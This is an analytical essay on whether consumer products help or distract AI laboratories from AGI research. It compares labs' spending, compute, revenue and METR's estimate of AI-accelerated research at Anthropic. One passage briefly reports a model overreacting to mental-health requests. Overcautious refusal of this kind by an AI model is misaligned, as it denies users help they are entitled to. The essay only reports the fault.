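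The case that companion data helps research is weaker. Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Character.AI, wrote of "a magical data feedback loop" between users and the model. But Shazeer told the No Priors podcast that emotion probably doesn't require a high level of intelligence, since a dog does it pretty well. When Wang asked him about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, he replied that a smarter model would be better at it. By his account, general research improves companions, and he gave no example of intimate conversation making a model better at anything else.

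Companion users produce one unusual kind of record, a conversation with the same AI that continues for months. These records could help a laboratory teach models to remember people and stay consistent. But a coding agent that works on one project for weeks would also produce long records, and a computer can partly check its results. A laboratory also doesn't need erotica to collect emotional conversations. By Chatterji and colleagues' figures, people were already sending ChatGPT about 50 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection in mid-2025.

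The bankruptcy auction gives a rough idea of what such data is worth. The winning bid covers the brand, the apps, the models and the chat histories of adult users, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Its cash portion is about $2 per monthly user. If building AGI required intimate conversations that were hard to get elsewhere, the leading laboratories would have had good reason to pay more. The price is an imperfect guide, because a coalition of states had objected to the sale of the chats, many of which mention self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and any well-known laboratory would have faced an outcry for buying them.

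### Safeguards and engineers' time

Defenders of adult mode can fairly say that it sounds like a rule change. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse sexual requests, so engineers might only have to undo some of that training.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's engineers had trouble getting models to produce sexual content reliably after they had been trained to avoid it. When the training data included such content, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Teaching a model to do one thing while still refusing something very similar is a general problem in AI safety, so the work may have taught OpenAI something useful. But the company could have studied the same problem with a less troublesome subject.

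Age checks were the other large task. OpenAI planned to have an AI system estimate users' ages instead of asking everyone for identification, but in internal tests the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify 90 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users that spring. Some of these errors would give teenagers access to erotica, and others would block adults until they proved their age. OpenAI could let fewer teenagers through by treating every doubtful case as a minor, but this would annoy more of the adults for whom it designed the feature.

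OpenAI has not published how much money or how many staff the age checks or the retraining required. The net-effect test would attribute only part of the age-check work to erotica. OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide in January 2026, two months before it shelved adult mode, and uses it to shield minors from graphic violence as well as sexual content. It would need that protection even if it never allowed erotica, and the work is far from finished. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as OpenAI had promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

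## Are workplace and coding tools a distraction or a route to AGI?

When OpenAI shelved erotica in March 2026, it was already turning to coding and office tools. These products also use chips and engineers that could have gone to research. Their defenders argue that they differ from entertainment because businesses pay more for a more capable model, which rewards a laboratory for making its models smarter. Computers can also check the results of much of this work, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. And a laboratory can use coding tools to speed up its own research.

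### What is a smarter model worth?

The AI researcher Gabriel Petersson made the commercial part of this case in June 2026. Consumers pay $20 a month and care little about frontier performance, he argued, while knowledge work costs $40 trillion a year. The gap really is enormous. If all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users paid $20 a month, OpenAI would take in:

1.2 billion × $20 × 12 = $288 billion a year

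That is 0.7% of $40 trillion.

The $40 trillion figure is probably too high. The world economy produces very roughly $115 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers. For the figure to be right, knowledge workers would have to earn about 70% of all pay, leaving 30% for farmers, builders, drivers and everyone else. Still, halving it would hardly change the comparison.

A bigger problem is that employers would spend only part of their wage bill on AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI can do a quarter of the job of an analyst who earns $80,000. The employer saves at most $20,000, minus the cost of checking the results, and won't switch unless it keeps a good part of the saving. Competition between laboratories then pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. The laboratory might end up with $2,000 a year, or 2.5% of the salary. The same share of the whole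 $40 trillion in wages would be $1 trillion, still more than three times what all ChatGPT users together would pay at $20 a month each. Petersson's conclusion therefore still holds, but his headline number is about 40 times the size of the market in this example.

His claim about consumers is only partly right. Most people ask ChatGPT for help with writing, practical advice and information, and older models could already do a lot of that well enough. But OpenAI's sales, about half of them to consumers, rose and then stalled in line with how people received GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

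How customers pay may matter more than who they are. When someone with a flat subscription uses a model more, the laboratory's costs rise but its revenue doesn't. Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from fees that rise with use, so a model that can work for six hours without help, rather than one hour, can bring in more money from a single request.

### Anthropic's early choice and OpenAI's turn

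Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that businesses will pay for capability. In mid-2025 Amodei said that most of its revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The Decoder reports that the company has deliberately avoided generating images, video and audio. It also has no shopping tools or web browser, and as a result it has few ordinary users. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT.

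Anthropic's best-known product, Claude Code, began as a side project. Boris Cherny wrote it while working in an experimental division of the company, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). It spread so fast among Anthropic's engineers that Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing them to use it. Anthropic released a preview to customers in February 2025. By February 2026, the tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its $30 billion funding round.

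Anthropic's annualised revenue was $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). It had reached $47 billion by May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that wanted Claude for coding.

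These customers also seem to notice when a rival's model is better, as the argument predicts. Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical quality. But he also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use its Fable model, and those concerns have nothing to do with how capable the model is.

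OpenAI copied the strategy in early 2026. Altman, Simo and Friar reviewed the company's projects and decided to put resources into Codex, its coding tool, which they thought they could sell to businesses, according to the *New York Times* story in DT Next. They also planned a desktop "super app" combining coding, chat and web browsing, and they kept building advertising for ChatGPT, so they did not give up on consumers. OpenAI's business sales doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which suggests the change worked commercially, though it is harder to tell from sales whether it brought AGI closer.

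### "Closing the loop"

The more ambitious argument is that coding tools will help build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes how the company's work has changed. In 2023 its staff began copying short pieces of code from a chatbot. By 2025 AI agents were editing whole files, and the agents of 2026 can run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would be able to build and train new models themselves, but the company gives no date for this.

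Mowshowitz sees closing the loop as the core bet in Anthropic's prospectus. Under that plan, the coding product is an early version of the system that is supposed to do the research. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to describe its best-selling product this way. But OpenAI has a similar plan, aiming for an AI that can carry out deep learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

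Writing code is only one part of building an AI model. A laboratory also needs people to work on the theory, turn small experimental models into full-sized ones, find or generate training data, and check that the result is safe, as Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* explains. AI would have to do all of this to create its successor without human help. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance that an AI system will be able to do so by the end of 2028 at 60%.

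### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Several measurements from 2026 bear on this, and they give very different numbers because they measure different things.

| What people measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Counts lines, not their value |
| Output that Anthropic researchers thought they produced, March 2026 | 4 times as much | Self-reported |
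| The same with Anthropic's best unreleased model, autumn 2026 | 12 times as much | Self-reported in informal polls |
| Time that open-source programmers took with AI, late 2025 | 4% to 18% less | Older tools; those who gain most may be missing |
| Progress of Anthropic's models on benchmarks since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | Covers tasks that are easy to grade |

The first figure comes from the June essay, in which Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR, giving his own opinion, describes a limit that helps explain why. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than code, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, they could at most double the time they spend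 on that work, even if writing code took no time. If each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before, they could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much, so either a lot of the new code is worth less than the old, or Claude has also taken over some of the planning and interpreting. Probably both are true. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which would have taken a human engineer about four years and which Anthropic would otherwise not have made.

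Staff estimates are also hard to trust. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the fourfold claim means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and employees who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood's writer thought this very unlikely in April.

METR has tried to avoid the problem by timing programmers as they worked on real tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made the work take 19% longer. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers from the first study took 18% less time and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most. The tools are also now a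 year old, a long time in this field.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. They combined many benchmark scores into a single measure of ability, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as adding that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

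METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, that estimate implies a pace of about 1.2 without AI.

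The philosopher Toby Ord reasonably objects that Mythos, one of the models in the data, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR did not rely mainly on the benchmark scores, which are just the public part of its evidence. That may be so, but outsiders have to take METR's word for the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought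 it "hard to say exactly how much".

Despite these doubts, the assessment changed some informed people's minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong.

Anthropic's staff think they are 12 times as productive, yet the models are improving only twice as fast (the last figure in the table). Staff may be overestimating their productivity, but there are also real reasons for a gap. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the time experiments take on scarce chips, and Anthropic found that human code review became a new bottleneck as the amount of code grew. An enormous increase in code can therefore lead to only a modest increase in progress. Doubling the pace is still a large gain, since it fits two years of progress into one.

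Anthropic's smaller experiments suggest which parts of research AI can already do. By April 2026 Claude could make a small training program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude is less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its best model to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude judged the model's idea better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But when Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had made a good choice, the model's idea was judged better only about 20% of the time.

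Anthropic did not have to sell anything to get this speed-up. Its engineers used Claude Code before customers did, and the newest models in METR's data are not for sale. A laboratory with enough money could train a model to program and keep it to itself. Under the net-effect test, then, the speed-up counts in favour of teaching models to code and only indirectly in favour of the product. The same distinction between model and app applied to Sora, but with code the two support each other much more. The training that pleases customers also produces the model that researchers use, and customers' money pays for the chips that run the researchers' agents.

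### Feedback from real work

Greg Brockman gave a different reason for OpenAI's change of direction. He told Kantrowitz that the company was moving beyond benchmarks and "almost cerebral demonstrations of capability", and that it needed to see how people used the technology in knowledge work in order to develop it further.

Such feedback can fill a gap. METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that ordinary work is messy because it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. These conditions are hard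 to reproduce in a benchmark, but a company that sells an AI agent to an insurance firm will encounter them within days.

Getting feedback to the researchers is difficult. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree, so it may learn more from complaints, cancelled contracts and its engineers' visits to customers than from millions of recorded tasks. Such feedback can show what a model is bad at without providing the examples needed to fix it. Brockman did not explain how OpenAI would solve this problem.

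### What workplace tools take from research

Selling to businesses also involves a lot of work with no obvious connection to general intelligence. Somebody has to connect the model to a customer's old databases, control which employees can see which files and satisfy the auditors. In a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, Anthropic stressed that companies moving to AI agents need security for their data, compliance with industry rules and resistance to attacks. In early 2026 OpenAI signed up consulting and private equity firms to help businesses adopt Frontier, its platform for AI agents. These partners do some of the work, but OpenAI's engineers still have to build the platform and support the partners.

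No laboratory has published how many engineers or chips it devotes to workplace and coding tools. Some of this work is also useful to research. A model that resists attackers' instructions is safer in any setting, and an agent that can find its way around a company's messy files has learned a skill it can use elsewhere. Other work, such as building a permissions menu for office administrators, is useful only to the product.

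A company that judges every project by whether it helps sell software to businesses could drop scientific work along with video, even though science is what Sora's critics wanted OpenAI to pursue. The *New York Times* story in DT Next lists a team looking for ways to speed up scientific research with AI among the "eclectic projects" that OpenAI had taken on before 2026. The newspaper doesn't report what became of the team.

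Another objection is that most businesses don't need highly intelligent AI. A company that uses AI to sort invoices wants consistent results at the lowest price, and has little reason to pay for a better model once it has one that is good enough. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that companies buying AI want financial discipline, and that going public will force it on Anthropic too. If such customers came to dominate the market, they would reward AI labs for making existing models cheaper rather than for building more capable ones.

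Part of the reply is that reliability is itself a kind of capability. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake. So a customer who asks only for fewer mistakes is also asking for a model that can do much longer jobs. Lower costs also help research, because serving customers with fewer chips leaves more for experiments. If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's difficult third quarter, the customers who spend the most seem so far to want the best model. This could change when cheap models become good enough for most programming.

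Enthusiasts probably worry most that success at coding won't carry over to open-ended work. Laboratories may just be getting very good at the one kind of job that suits their training methods. Anthropic has some evidence against this. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up from about 26% six months earlier. But another copy of Claude did the grading, and these were still programming tasks, such as finding out why thousands of training jobs had crashed. The results are weak evidence that Claude could run a hospital's budget or decide which disease to study.

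Anthropic answers that the carry-over may not need to be direct. Its essay argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at, while ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. An AI that only did this routine work would still speed up the search for whatever is missing. This argument seems right, and METR's estimate supports it, but it fails if what is missing is an idea that faster routine work would never turn up, which Anthropic concedes is possible.

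### Is "consumer or business" the right line?

Coding tools don't fit neatly into a dispute about consumer products, because both businesses and individuals buy them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that enterprise use had grown to over half of Claude Code's revenue, which implies that close to half came from individuals and perhaps small firms. These customers aren't all professional programmers. Anthropic studied about 235,000 people's sessions with Claude Code to learn whether people with no formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work.

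Brockman rejected the distinction too. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was choosing the applications that mattered most, not simply moving from consumers to businesses. A personal assistant was one of his top two. The super app is meant for both markets.

The more informative questions are whether a product runs on the laboratory's main model, whether harder tasks bring in more money, and whether the laboratory can learn from the results. By those measures, a bank's contract for a spreadsheet add-on may do less for research than a student's $20 subscription that includes Codex. The bank pays far more, but OpenAI can learn more freely from the student's work.

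## How do laboratories with few or no consumer products compare?

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed without ChatGPT, so the closest substitute is to compare it with laboratories that have no consumer product or that get their money from another business. These laboratories also differ from OpenAI in age, staff, secrecy and access to chips, so every comparison is imperfect. The purest case is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded with two colleagues in June 2024.

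### Safe Superintelligence

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence called superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at intellectual work, its only goal and its only product. It promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". The company is organized around the critics' argument that consumer products distract from building advanced AI.

Sutskever defended the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its rivals, but Sutskever argued from "simple math" that the gap was much smaller than it looked. He said that rivals spend much of their money on inference. A company with a product also needs a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and its researchers spend much of their time on product features. In his account, SSI avoids these demands on its money and its researchers' time.

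OpenAI's 2025 accounts allow a check of the arithmetic. If SSI spent its $3 billion evenly over three years, which is a guess, it spent $1 billion a year.

| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Multiple of SSI's $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 34 | 34 |
| Research and development | 19 | 19 |
| Research compute, if it was half of the cloud bill | 8 | 8 (if SSI spent everything on chips) |

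Excluding inference, sales and administration does shrink the gap, but OpenAI still spent 19 times as much on research. Patel raised much the same objection, citing public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that the rivals' research compute is "fragmented" among many projects and kinds of data. This is the better part of his argument, because if OpenAI divided its research compute equally among eight lines of work, each would get about as much as SSI could give to its only one. But OpenAI presumably doesn't divide it equally, and its biggest line of work, the GPT models, is the most likely to compete with whatever SSI is building.

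SSI's actual spending on chips was probably well below $1 billion a year. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and that the deal would increase SSI's compute by "an order of magnitude". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months. According to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), Bloomberg put the investment at $5 billion. If SSI had already been spending $1 billion a year on compute, ten times as much could cost $10 billion a year, and Nvidia's money would last six months. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, and Nvidia may have offered generous terms, but SSI's earlier spending was still probably modest. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research, that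 half is three times all the money SSI has raised.

Sutskever also questioned whether new ideas need so many chips. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the current era of AI, ran on two chips, and he said that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel answered that the transformer became famous only after people tested it with increasing compute, and Sutskever agreed. So a small laboratory may well be able to find the next big idea, but it might struggle to distinguish it from ideas that work only at a small scale. When Nvidia invested, Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", which fits both accounts.

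He also had second thoughts about releasing nothing. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "maybe". He liked being insulated from the "rat race" of the market, but might change course if superintelligence turned out to be a long way off. He had also come to think that it was important for people to see powerful AI at work, and that reading an essay about it was no substitute. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

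Another part of Sutskever's answer brings him still closer to the defenders of products. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Such a system would have to be deployed to finish learning. On this view, deployment is part of the research only once a laboratory has a model that can learn this way, so the argument doesn't support launching a video app before then.

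By late 2026 SSI had about 50 staff and had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's forecast *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* In August Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, said a language model was about to appear, but none did. Around the same time, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, having no customers hasn't freed him from commercial pressure altogether. It also didn't stop Daniel Gross, one of SSI's founders, from leaving for Meta in 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company.

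SSI's silence is hard to interpret because the company is young and secretive, and may have results that it has shown only to Nvidia and a few others. SSI also relies indirectly on the product business. According to The Decoder, it did its research mainly on chips from Google, which is also an investor. Google's money comes largely from advertising, and Nvidia's from selling chips to companies such as OpenAI. Both would probably have had less to spare for a laboratory with no revenue if nobody had made a popular AI product.

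### Money from search and social media

Google DeepMind has a much longer record. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. For years it had hardly any products of its own, and Google's advertising business covered its losses. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forgave a debt of £1.1 billion. In those years DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and a colleague a share of a Nobel Prize.

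A laboratory can do excellent research for a decade without selling anything to the public, but it needs someone to fund it. DeepMind's funding came from the owner of the world's most popular search engine, which is a consumer product even if few people consider it a step towards AGI.

Google's lack of a chatbot product is a weak explanation for why it fell behind OpenAI in language models. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and Google declined to release the chatbot that Noam Shazeer built there. But OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, when it was still relying on investors' money, including $1 billion from Microsoft.

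In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group now makes Gemini, a direct competitor to ChatGPT. So Google's recovery came after its researchers had taken on a consumer product. But the merger also put more people and chips in one group, and either could explain the recovery just as well.

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the large laboratories were using in December 2025 for research and serving users combined. It measures this in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

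| Laboratory | Main source of money | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, ChatGPT and business customers | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's other businesses | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Anthropic | Investors and business customers | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |

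Google DeepMind, funded by Google's advertising, has had about as much compute as OpenAI, funded by ChatGPT and investors. Google could have given DeepMind far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's share goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and sells Gemini to companies. DeepMind shares the rest with systems such as content recommendation. A laboratory with a rich parent company doesn't need a chatbot to pay for its chips, but it still has to compete for them with the parent's products.

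The same is true of Meta, which owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented. In mid-2025 Meta was using about half of it to choose posts and advertisements for people's feeds, according to outside estimates that Epoch AI cites. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made frontier AI a priority. He offered top researchers enormous pay and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute".

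In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up, although Meta's laboratory may have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic. Money from another business evidently doesn't guarantee good research. But Meta had only recently reorganised its AI work, and a laboratory needs time to turn new staff and chips into models. Meta was also building consumer AI products, such as the Vibes video feed, so we can't separate the effect of the outside money from the effect of the products.

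### DeepSeek's small budget

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had a much smaller patron, a hedge fund called High-Flyer whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs DeepSeek. DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model whose methods it published, from an earlier model, V3, and its technical report on V3 gives the size of the final training run:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

Many people took this figure for the whole cost of the research, although DeepSeek had written that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Final training runs made up about 10% to 23% of research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3's compute cost about $25 million to $58 million in total. This estimate excludes salaries and the further training that produced R1, but it is only about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

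DeepSeek is the best evidence that a laboratory can get close to the frontier without revenue from consumers, but it is weaker evidence that a laboratory can lead without it. DeepSeek knew that training a model to reason at length would work because OpenAI had shown it with o1, four months before R1. It also built on published research from other laboratories. Following is usually cheaper than leading, and DeepSeek saved money partly because OpenAI and others had already paid to find out what didn't work.

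High-Flyer also gave DeepSeek a head start in hardware, having bought around 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek did have a consumer product, a free chatbot that reached the top of Apple's list of free apps in January 2025, but the research came first, so the app's success can't have paid for it.

### Other start-ups without a chatbot

SSI belongs to a wave of new research companies, often called neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded within two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had anything to sell. Investors will clearly fund research without a product, but OpenAI raised more than five times as much in its $122 billion round, so neolabs' funding is small by frontier standards.

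Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in February 2025, has made more of its work public than SSI has. It offers adaptable models to researchers and businesses and has no mass-market chatbot. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and said it was not the strongest available. A second model followed in November.

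Thinking Machines trained that second model on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks, and it improved at coding, reasoning and office work, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. But the company acknowledged that the model was not fully suited to conversation, because it formatted text badly, was too wordy and overreacted to some requests about mental health. Ratings and corrections from ordinary users might have helped to fix these faults, though the formatting may be poor only because Thinking Machines, a young company with $2 billion, has not yet worked on it.

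Periodic Labs chose science over consumer products. Liam Fedus, who had led the later stages of model training at OpenAI, founded it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials researcher from Google DeepMind. They announced $300 million in funding on the day OpenAI launched Sora. They plan to have AI propose new materials, such as better superconductors, and robots make and test them, so that the AI can check its proposals against experimental results.

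Periodic Labs' work looks like the research that Sora's critics wanted, and it suggests that scientists who want to do such research can find backers. It doesn't show that Sora drove those scientists out of OpenAI, because Fedus left in March, six months before the Sora app appeared. We can also learn little from Periodic Labs about how much faster research goes without a consumer business. Its $300 million is less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, the chemistry limits how fast its robots can work, and a laboratory could discover an important superconductor without getting closer to AGI.

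### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI, by contrast, has the world's largest consumer chatbot. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The cause was a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI also revised 14 others. By then a computer could check the proofs of about 42% of the main results.

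International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s. The model made publishable progress on about one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. The month before, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for nearly 90 years, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

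Finding the proofs took very little computing. OpenAI put the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. For an earlier set of ten results, which OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes, the model's work would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged developers, or $200 for each problem. If each of the 4,000 attempts had cost the same, the bill would have been:

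4,000 × $200 = $800,000

That is less than Sora was reportedly losing in a day. The October problems may have cost several times as much, but even then, serving ChatGPT's users hardly reduced the chips available for mathematics. Nearly all the expense went into building a model capable of the work.

The release shows that a laboratory serving a billion people can also do research at the frontier. A critic might reply that OpenAI published the results about six months after it closed Sora and started to concentrate its efforts. But Sora's chips provided only about 1% of the computing power Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and ChatGPT was bigger than ever. OpenAI had also been working on reasoning models since at least 2024.

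It is less clear that ChatGPT deserves the credit. The chatbot attracted money and staff, but OpenAI also started almost nine years before SSI. Mathematics suits OpenAI's training methods unusually well because its answers can be checked. OpenAI also chose to publish, so its output looks larger next to that of a laboratory that keeps everything secret. The ten earlier results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release as its next major model, so it is hard to separate the research from the product work.

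### What can so few laboratories show?

DeepMind's early work shows that a laboratory can do outstanding research without a consumer AI product, and Anthropic reached the frontier by selling mainly to businesses. OpenAI's work in mathematics shows that a laboratory with a huge consumer business can also do outstanding research.

The cases can't show how much a product speeds up or slows down a given laboratory, because there are too few laboratories and they differ in too many other important ways. OpenAI differs from SSI in its products, but also in its age, its staff of thousands, its tens of billions of dollars and its willingness to publish.

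A laboratory with both popular products and strong research may owe the products to the research. OpenAI, for example, had a chatbot worth launching because its researchers had already built a good language model. The famous examples are also a biased sample. People remember DeepMind because it found a patron, and they have mostly forgotten the research companies that ran out of money before they could show results.

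Comparing one laboratory with itself at different times removes some of these differences, but not enough. For example, a comparison of OpenAI before and after ChatGPT would still have to account for its computing power, which grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 alone.

SSI may provide the most useful evidence. FutureSearch expects it to have a frontier model around April 2031, with very wide uncertainty. If it gets there much sooner on its $8 billion, that would be a serious argument for doing without products. A failure would be harder to interpret. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that Sutskever told associates he was climbing a "different mountain" from OpenAI's, so SSI might fail because of its research approach rather than its lack of products.
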